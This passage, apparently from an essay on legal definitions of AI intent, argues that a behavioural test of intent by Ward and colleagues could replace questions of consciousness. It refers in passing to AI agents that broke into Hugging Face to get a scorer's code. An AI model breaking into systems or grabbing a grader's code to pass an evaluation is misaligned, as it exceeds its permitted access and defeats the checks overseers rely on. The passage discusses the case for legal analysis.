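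If legislators passed such a law, they could define intent by a test like Ward and colleagues' and leave consciousness out. A sceptic could apply the test without believing the machine really intends anything, much as a judge can find that a company intended to defraud its customers without believing the company has a mind. The dispute would then be about evidence, for example of whether the agents would still have broken into Hugging Face if they had already had the scorer's code. OpenAI's decision to block access to the main model would matter more to that case than philosophical arguments such as the Chinese room.
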